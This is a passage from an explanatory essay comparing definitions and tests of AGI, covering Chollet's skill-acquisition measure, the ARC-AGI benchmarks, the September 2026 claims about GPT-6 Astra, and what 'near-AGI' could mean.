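All three programs would get the same rating in a tournament. But on Chollet's measure, the fast learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one, and the third program has no intelligence.

Spreadsheets, chess engines and search engines all belong in the last row, as does a phone, however many apps it has. Their makers supplied everything they can do, so their skill is multiplied by zero, and improving that skill doesn't change the result. A search engine adds new pages every day, but it uses them for the same task. Chollet's definition excludes these tools for the reason most people would give, while profit thresholds and economic tests need extra conditions to exclude them.

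Chess programs that teach themselves are slightly harder to judge. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so it would get some credit for learning, but not much, because it needed millions of games. Chollet distinguishes between the system that learns and the finished program it produces, such as a chess engine on a laptop.

These scores are also impossible to calculate exactly, because Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, measures information by the length of the shortest program. He offers the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every possible mind on one absolute scale, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one. He therefore wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people.

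The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has turned this into a definition of AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An adult meets this definition if "a human" means a typical one. Read literally, the definition also requires the ability to learn skills that very few people could ever learn.

### Colored grids

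Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids, in which the second grid is a changed version of the first. The change might complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line so that it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the result of applying it to a new grid, with every square correct.

Each of the 1,000 tasks is unique, and Chollet kept 200 private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. The tasks require no language or facts, only what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to have from birth. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each task.

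ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but its tasks combine several rules or apply them in sequence. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. The last column of the table uses 85%, the score ARC Prize required for the grand prize in its contests on the first two versions.

| Version | Released | Typical time for people | Early AI result | An AI scored above 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 30 seconds a task | About 20% (2020 contest winner) | December 2024 |
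| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes a task | 24% (2025 contest winner) | By June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 8 minutes a game | Under 1% (leading models) | September 2026 |

The first version lasted five years, the second at most 15 months and the third less than six.

Making language models bigger raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1 only slightly. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Because GPT-4o was already doing well on many other benchmarks, these results are good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 measured something most benchmarks had missed.

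Contest scores have risen more slowly than those of the big companies' models, because entrants must run their systems offline. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, four teams passed 85%, and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

### Games without instructions

Chollet noted in 2019 that real problem-solving involves trying things out, while answers to his tasks were mostly just marked right or wrong. He suggested an interactive test that would measure how much feedback a test-taker needed. ARC-AGI-3 is roughly such a test, with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

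The scoring compares a system's actions with people's. For each level the score is:

(human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level. If it is 10, an AI that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the AI at five times the human figure to save money. It also limits the extra credit an AI can get for using fewer actions than the human figure, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere.

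Later levels count for more, with level 5 worth five times as much as level 1. If an AI matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can think for any length of time without lowering its score. This fits Chollet's idea of measuring experience but leaves out other kinds of efficiency. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the better run at about $19,000. That is roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

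ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. Everyone who tried one of the 25 public games finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished another. People finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games, and the private games are harder. A typical adult would therefore score well below 100%, so a threshold of 100% would exclude most people.

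Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July. By mid-November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored above 97%.

### Practicing for the test

One explanation for such a rapid rise is that developers trained their models for the format. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of its test, intentionally or not. Developers can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them and check its answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles use those colors for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers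 and didn't mention ARC.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder because its private games are deliberately different from the public ones and from each other. Early tests also showed that a prepared strategy can transfer poorly. With a harness hand-built by researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Developers could have made thousands of practice games like those in ARC-AGI-3, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. In Chollet's formula, that practice would increase a model's priors and so reduce its score. The published ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't adjust for it, because it counts only actions during the test. In April Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He may well be right, since near-perfect results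 on unfamiliar games are hard to get by memorizing, but the scores can't show how much of the improvement was in learning generally rather than in learning this sort of game.

People have had practice too. The human testers were adults in San Francisco, and many had probably played video games for years and knew that pressing an arrow key usually moves something. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", but they couldn't remove the effects of a lifetime of using screens. Chollet also admits that the list of what people know from birth is uncertain. In 2019 he wrote that nobody should use such a test on an AI with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, a rule that would probably disqualify every large language model. His formula is less strict, because it counts only knowledge relevant to the task.

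### Whether the games measure anything broader

Working out small games could be just another narrow skill, as chess turned out to be. Chollet acknowledged this risk in 2019, calling his claims for the test "highly speculative" and comparing them to the 1970s hope that progress in chess would lead to general abilities. He also hadn't yet shown that scores predict anything outside the test.

In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% and 78.1% on the first two versions of ARC but only 5.81% on the third, so a model can do well on still puzzles and badly on games. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% on the games but 41.3% on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both results suggest that ARC scores measure a real ability, but a narrower one than the ability to acquire "any skill a human can".

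It isn't entirely clear what that ability is. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success depends more on perception than on planning. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could nearly master a game in the same format once it had the right strategy. The harness also had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's score, which suggests that keeping track of earlier reasoning matters too.

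Using fewer actions isn't always smarter. A cautious player who presses a button twice to check what it does will score lower than one who guesses correctly. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly warns against using human-like efficiency as a standard for good reasoning. Comparing an AI's action count with a person's is still useful, because an AI that needs five times as many moves has probably not understood the game.

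### Experts who have stopped learning

Hospitals would still want to employ a surgeon who could perform 50 operations perfectly but never learn another. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a particular task done. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) goes further by questioning whether intelligence is just the efficient acquisition of skill, though it agrees that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

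Testing only the ability to learn is a serious limitation for a threshold. A system that learned nothing after its release but already had the skills of every existing profession could put millions of people out of work. It could also be dangerous, and a regulator using such a test would miss that. The opposite case is a bright child, who learns quickly but can't yet do any job. Legg and Hutter treat the difference between a child and an adult as a matter of how long a test allows for learning.

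ARC-AGI-3 tests what a system can learn in the short time it spends on one game. A model could do well and remember nothing the next day, so the test can't detect the weakness in long-term memory that gave GPT-5 a zero on that part of the AGI score. Learning a trade, by contrast, takes months and requires people to build on what they learned earlier. Aguilera Briones concludes that task performance, a cognitive profile and skill acquisition are three different quantities, so a system can be ahead on one and behind on another.

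### What a perfect score proves

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't be proof of AGI, and it repeated this after GPT-6 Astra's results in September. It does consider those results meaningful progress. They show that an AI can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves and achieve a goal in it without instructions. But unlike most real problems, the games are small, with fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

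This position is consistent, because a system that isn't AGI can also pass a test that any AGI would pass. In April, when the leading models scored below 1%, ARC Prize could reasonably cite the gap between them and people as evidence that AGI hadn't arrived. Closing the gap removed that evidence but didn't prove that AGI had arrived. However, a test that can only rule systems out isn't a threshold for AGI, and ARC Prize plans to replace each version as AI catches up.

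Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here once it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This test resembles Legg's proposal to have teams search for a system's weak points. Its result would depend on how hard people look, since someone might find such a task next year even if nobody finds one this year.

ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes better versions of itself. Both matter a great deal for forecasting what AI will do. But most adults have never invented anything important, so ordinary people may not be able to pass tests of innovation.

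## How the definitions judge GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later, Jensen Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived." Whether they were right depends on the definition of AGI, and for many definitions, nobody has checked whether the model qualifies.

### The claims of September 2026

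Brockman's position was less definite than his slogan. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing". OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize, but he now thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

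His colleagues gave other answers at about the same time. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had told TIME a week earlier that OpenAI wasn't quite there, but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. When a reporter asked Brockman if he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft contract and was now more of a spiritual concept. At the start of the year, a panel of experts would still have had to confirm a formal declaration.

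Huang's post was also advertising for Nvidia. Roytburg reports that Huang mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that he promised 400,000 more. On the day of the post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. TechSpot reports that in August Huang had called the AGI milestone senseless.

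The AGI Society replied on September 10 that neither man had specified a definition, a test or how much evidence would be enough. It then collected Astra's results, including these four:

- 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI also lists under computer use
- 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work

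These scores are impressive, but they don't show where human level is, because the tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compare the model only with other models. Almost every adult would score zero on the mathematics, while an office worker might score above or below 41.4% on AutomationBench. The OSWorld figure also includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work offline.

In the same tables, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam (65.0% to 57.2%), a very hard test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (65.7 to 61.2). If overall benchmark scores made Astra an AGI, they would presumably have made Fable 5.1 one too.

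Brockman's better argument was about computer use. He told Stratechery that an AI used to need a specially written connector for each program, and that many programs had no way to attach one. A model that can read the screen and use a mouse and keyboard can try anything a person can do at a computer, though it won't necessarily succeed. Such a model differs from a smartphone, which can't do a task until someone writes an app for it.

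Other systems' work can also be mistaken for Astra's. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and that Astra only helped to formalize and check it. Astra does deserve some credit for helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, which improved on the previous best bound of 240.

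OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2, so a verdict on GPT-6 Astra no longer covers the best AI available.

### The model or the system around it

On ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The explanation in the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right.

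The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model carries forward. The other harness preserves the reasoning and compresses long conversations so that early events aren't lost. According to ARC Prize, it also reduced the cost of the runs from about $26,000 to $19,000.

The gain was largest at the "low" reasoning setting, where Astra's score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. With reasoning set to "none", the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Astra would have had little or no reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game.

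OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model had to work out the game again after every move. It also lost its oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, despite their worry that this resembles crediting a person with a calculator's ability.

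The calculator comparison fits some harnesses much better than others. A calculator does arithmetic that its owner may be unable to do, but the harness behind the 99.9% only gives Astra back what Astra has already seen and worked out. A person who forgot every thought after each move would play badly too, and the human testers were allowed to keep their memories. So most of the extra 37 points seem to come from Astra's own ability.

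By contrast, researchers had put a strategy into the hand-built harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 nearly master one game, so they supplied much of the ability.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no way to run code. A fair comparison would be with programmers who could also run code.

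The model seems to matter more than the harness. In the harness that preserves memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on private games, which are harder. Changing the model therefore added about 62 points in that harness, and it added about 49 in the standard one. Changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The comparison between models is rough because the two sets of games differ.

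Testing "the whole system" also requires a rule about what the system includes. A sensible rule would exclude people, because otherwise any software would count as generally intelligent when combined with a person. It would include whatever customers get with the product. Under that rule the higher score counts, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, use the same memory settings as the test that produced it.

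Brockman takes a similar view of memory. He told Stratechery that it matters little whether a system stores memories in its network or in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt. That seems reasonable if the scratchpad persists, but Forrester notes that what Astra learned during the games was lost when the run ended.

The choice of harness may not matter if the standard is a typical person. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, and Astra beat that figure in both harnesses. The choice matters to ARC Prize, which believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

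### The argument in Nature

Some researchers thought the question was settled before Astra existed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued in the journal Nature that February that current language models already have general intelligence. There are four of them, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Their argument goes roughly like this:

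1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. No individual person can do all of them, and people make mistakes, so neither perfection nor universal mastery is necessary.
3. People judge each other's intelligence by behavior, without looking inside anyone's head, so they should judge machines in the same way.
4. Language models now behave with a breadth and depth that would be more than enough evidence in a person.
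5. So language models are generally intelligent.

For step 4, they describe three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson summarizes for their university. The lowest is basic literacy and conversation. In a 2025 study at the same university, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it. They thought the best models had reached the lower two tiers.

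Chen and colleagues don't offer a threshold. In passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they write that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but that humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't. The spreadsheet presumably belongs with the calculator. The phone is harder to place because it does many things, often very well, and fails only if the abilities have to be flexible.

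Step 2 usefully corrects definitions that no adult could meet, but it doesn't imply that a machine can lack *any* ability that some people lack and still qualify as AGI. Some people can't do calculus and some can't draw, but nearly everyone can remember last week, so a machine that can't is missing a more basic ability.

The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found another weak point in the argument, which defines general intelligence by what humans can do but then dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favor of humans. Chen and colleagues reply to that demand with the example of Stephen Hawking, who was plainly intelligent although he could barely move. The example counters the claim that intelligence needs a moving body, but it doesn't explain why a definition based on human tasks should leave out motor tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) raises the related objection that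 the argument slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that success on benchmarks isn't general intelligence. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models stayed confident. That is a good reason to test a system's judgment in cases where it should be unsure, since the problem won't show up in cases where its answers match people's.

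The paper's other evidence is out of date. It says that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and that the models' mathematical results mostly recombined existing techniques. Models now finish week-long software tasks and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Its history of the term is also selective. It treats economic definitions as a later weakening, but Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in industry and war.

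In *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection, to step 3. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behavior, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so nobody needs to suppose that they are intelligent. But people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it finds a proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful."

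The philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection at Daily Nous is stronger. A large enough table of stored answers could carry on any typed conversation without being intelligent. So intelligence can't consist of behavior, and it is reasonable to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person. This refutes the idea that the right outputs guarantee intelligence. It is less useful for judging Astra, because such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe, and because an employer or a regulator may care only about what the system can do.

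The researchers who popularized the term don't agree either. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first large language models. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. (For a test of human-level ability, doing what Goertzel can do would be a fairly good result. He didn't say that it can do *everything* he can.)

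### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each definition to the ordinary tools and to Astra. "Untested" means that nobody has published the result the definition calls for.

| Definition | What it measures | Spreadsheet or smartphone | GPT-6 Astra | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion clause | Profit | Phone passes | Hasn't earned it; ability to earn it untested | A profit forecast that both companies accept |
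| Billion-dollar company | Business success without human help | Both fail | Untested | One confirmed case |
| Transformative AI | Change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Both fail | Too early to tell | Years of economic data |
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous work at most paid jobs | Both fail | Probably fails (20.8% of freelance projects) | An agreed list of work and trials in real jobs |
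| Withdrawing the AI or dismissing the people | Which loss is larger | Both fail | Untested | Output without the people |
| Time horizon | Length of task finished alone | Both fail | About a working week in software; untested in most other fields | Long tasks from other fields |
| DeepMind's levels | Performance and generality | Both fail if learning is compulsory | Untested | The list of tasks |
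| AGI score | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | About 2% and 9% | Untested | Results for all ten, especially long-term memory |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Share of adults beaten on each | Untested, but both would fail | Untested | Private tasks and a human sample |
| General factor | How models rank across benchmarks | No verdict | No verdict | Human scores on the same benchmarks |
| Universal intelligence | Rewards in every computable environment | No exact score possible | No exact score possible | An agreed reference machine |
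| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning new tasks | Both score zero | Near-perfect on small games; otherwise untested | Learning that lasts for months |
| "Competent" AGI, stage one of four | Learning, collaboration and tool-building | Both fail | Passes narrowly | An outside check |
| The argument in Nature | Breadth and depth of ability | Spreadsheet fails; phone untested | Passes | A stated minimum |

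The profit clause is the only one that an ordinary product clearly meets. It is much less clear which definitions Astra meets, and Astra is wholly or partly untested under eight of the 14.

The two definitions that Astra passes require relatively little. Forrester's consultants wrote their criteria in August 2025, so they can't fairly be accused of fitting the definition to Astra. But their first stage requires only closely supervised work in one domain. On collaboration, they credit Astra with clarifying goals through conversation, though it doesn't adapt to someone's preferences over months. The argument in Nature sets no minimum, so it's hard to tell how much worse a model could be and still pass.

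### The DAF-AGI study

Aguilera Briones made a similar comparison more formally, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. His method, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), scores existing definitions on five criteria for how well they could settle a public dispute. A separate audit covers who wrote each definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check that result, and who may change the definition.

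He grouped the definitions by what each one counts as an achievement, then tested one claim against all of them. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The results were:

- **Task performance:** certified.
- **Levels of capability, as in DeepMind's framework:** not certified.
- **Psychological profile, as in the AGI score:** not certified.
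- **Skill acquisition, as in Chollet's work:** not certified.
- **Economic substitution:** undecided without evidence that AI was replacing labor.
- **The deflationary position, which rejects any single test:** no yes-or-no answer.

The first result isn't very surprising, because the claim is about task performance. "Many" is an easy condition to meet, since even a phone does many tasks that used to need a person. Aguilera Briones thinks people find the claim persuasive because it combines that easy condition with the impressive phrase "well-educated adult". Anyone who took the phrase seriously would have to check whether the system also has such an adult's other abilities, including memory.

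He also chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the demonstration alone. He says others need to repeat the work before anyone can treat the method as validated.

Some of the verdicts would probably change with Astra, though they would still disagree. The skill-acquisition verdict would probably move towards yes. It was written when the best contest entry had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra, though ARC Prize still doesn't call it AGI. The economic verdict would move from undecided towards no, because Astra has since failed about four fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The psychological verdict can't change until someone gives Astra the tests.

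The claims of September 2026 do worse in the audit. Brockman's company sells the model, and Huang's sells the chips. Neither man stated a criterion, so outsiders had nothing to certify.

### Whether evidence could settle the question

Aguilera Briones suspects that better tests alone will never end the argument. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. Competent people argue endlessly about how to apply these terms because people use them to express approval as well as to describe. Two people may agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers but disagree on whether it is a democracy, because they value those things differently.

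"Intelligence" is similar in that it is a compliment, has many parts, and is used by people who know that others use it differently. Aguilera Briones doesn't claim that it meets all of Gallie's conditions. He leaves open, for example, whether the rival definitions share a model case. They probably do, since Chen and colleagues and Vannacci all start from human beings.

The reaction to GPT-4 in 2023 supports him. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version, critics largely accepted their account of what the model did but disputed whether that counted as general intelligence.

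But the table suggests that this explains only part of the disagreement over Astra. Some of the disagreement is factual, because nobody has established whether Astra can remember a colleague's preferences for six months or keep an ordinary office job. If it could do both, and beat most adults on all ten of DeepMind's faculties, it would probably meet most of the definitions based on ability. Maudlin and Vannacci might still object, because their doubts concern how the machine works. At the other extreme, nobody argues that a calculator is an AGI. Values matter most for systems between these extremes, and Astra seems to be one of them.

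Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would dispute a system that had really crossed the threshold. This follows only if everyone uses the same threshold. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a humanlike mechanism could still deny that machines were intelligent after they had taken over every job.

A contested concept can still have a working definition. People mature at different speeds and in different ways, and no study could discover that adulthood begins at exactly 18, but the law needs an age, so legislators choose one. They can also change it, as Britain's did when they lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970. Aguilera Briones likewise wants public institutions to be able to choose, check and revise their own definition of AGI, instead of taking one from the companies.

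## What "near-AGI" could mean

People who hesitate to say that AGI has arrived often say that it is near. The phrase can mean at least five things, and each can be written as a condition that someone could check:

1. **A high percentage.** The system scores at least 90%, say, on a composite test where 100% means AGI.
2. **All but one.** The system meets every condition in a definition of AGI except one.
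3. **The rung below.** The system is one level below the level called AGI on some ladder.
4. **Most of a bundle.** The system succeeds at a stated number of tasks from a fixed list, such as three out of four.
5. **Soon.** Forecasters give at least an even chance that some system will meet a stated definition within, say, three years.

### Who means what

Greg Brockman used two of these readings in one interview in spring 2026. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said "I'm basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI "within the next couple years". The second statement is a forecast. The first, if it measures progress towards AGI, needs a composite test, and he didn't name one. It could also mean that he was 70 to 80% convinced.

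Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) used "nears" for a model that supposedly had one item left on a list of four, which fits either "all but one" or "most of a bundle". The day after GPT-6 Astra launched, Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) called the model "proto-AGI", which suggests the level below AGI. "All but one" wouldn't fit here, because Bauschard thought the evidence didn't yet show three things: open-ended invention, superiority at most valuable work, and robust human-level intelligence across real life.

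Banyan Hill's investment article *The Pieces of AGI Are Falling Into Place* counts achievements such as an olympiad medal as pieces of AGI and concludes that AGI is close. But counting these achievements doesn't show how many pieces are missing unless we know how many AGI requires in total.

The table tries one version of each reading on the test cases:

| Version of "near-AGI" | Ordinary tools | Well-educated adult | GPT-6 Astra |
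|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on the AGI score | All fail (the phone gets about 9%) | Typical score unknown | Untested |
| One of DeepMind's two conditions missing (performance and generality) | All pass | Passes | Passes |
| One rung below "Competent AGI" | All fail, as narrow systems | Passes | Passes, if rated like other chatbots |
| Three of the four tasks for "weakly general AI" | All fail | Passes | Probably passes |
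| AGI expected within three years | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Under the second row, a chess engine is, surprisingly, only one condition short of AGI, because it beats everyone at chess and lacks only generality. The same is true of a spreadsheet, which adds faster than any person.

### Percentages, missing conditions and rungs

A percentage score doesn't show how hard the remaining points are to get, so reading it as a distance from success can mislead. In April 2026, Semafor reported that leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. That September, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

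Percentages also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose AGI required a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, and a system had reached 40 hours. Measured in hours, the system would be 2% of the way there. But horizons have grown by doubling, and going from one minute to 2,000 hours takes about 17 doublings. The system would have completed about 11 of them, or about two thirds.

Extrapolating even a steady trend in the AGI score can mislead. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, the other 43 points would take about 42 more months, until early 2029. But meeting that date would require rapid progress in long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero throughout those 29 months.

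That ability also shows why the meaning of "all but one" depends on which ability is missing. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* compares its absence to amnesia, because the AI has to relearn the context in every interaction. A system that lacked only this ability would be frustrating to work with, while one that lacked only a sense of musical rhythm could do nearly every job, even though both are one condition short. Missing abilities may differ just as much in how hard they are to add, since one might need a few weeks of extra training and another a research breakthrough.

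Defining "near-AGI" as the level below AGI requires first deciding which level is AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that DeepMind's levels provide a structured space for placing systems but no single threshold. If AGI means "Competent AGI", the level below is "Emerging", where DeepMind put ChatGPT in 2023. If it means "Exceptional AGI", the level below requires beating 90% of skilled adults at most tasks. Forrester's scale has no level below AGI, which is the lowest of its four stages.

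### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

The best-known bundle comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date when one system could do four things:

- **Conversation:** reliably pass a Turing test of the standard needed for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange text messages with people and programs and try to tell them apart.
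- **Common sense:** score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."
- **Mathematics:** reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages.
- **A video game:** learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

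The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe its progress in the game. Without this rule, a developer could pass by combining a chatbot, a program trained on Winograd schemas, an equation solver that reads images, and a program that plays this one game. A short launcher program would identify the type of input and start the right program. The package would do all four tasks, but it couldn't do a task outside them, such as planning a dinner.

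The rule doesn't stop a developer from training one network on only these four tasks. That network would be a single system and could probably explain itself, but it might be poor at everything else. Preventing this would require testing it on tasks the developer doesn't know in advance.

In February 2026, Blockchain.News reported the business professor Ethan Mollick's claim that AI had met three of the four conditions. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are three different models, and the rule forbids combining them. A newer model could probably do all three, so this may not matter much.

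The Turing test is more doubtful. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers it the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who looks for faults. GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute chats, but expert judges with more time might have detected it.

A system can also fail the test for reasons other than a lack of ability. The person who set up an AGI question on Manifold, a site for betting on predictions, would throw out a result if the judges had spotted the AI because it was too smart or too fast. Another user objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting it was an AI.

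The remaining condition is the Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of this game and the single-system rule. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has finished the puzzle game *Portal* by itself in about 24 hours, at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. This wouldn't meet the Atari condition, because the software paused the game while Astra was thinking and gave it the player's position. *Portal* is also an old game with plenty of published walkthroughs. Still, a model that can finish it could probably explore 24 rooms of a much simpler game.

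A typical adult would fail one of the four conditions, because only a quarter of students reach the 75th percentile in mathematics.

Metaculus has a stricter question about the first "general" AI. According to Manifold's discussion, one system must pass a Turing test of at least two hours with expert judges, build a model car from the instructions, and score 90% on a set of programming problems. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each subject. The minimum for each subject limits how much high scores in some subjects can make up for low scores in others, which most of the other bundles don't do. But the model car task excludes any AI without a robot body.

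### What "soon" describes

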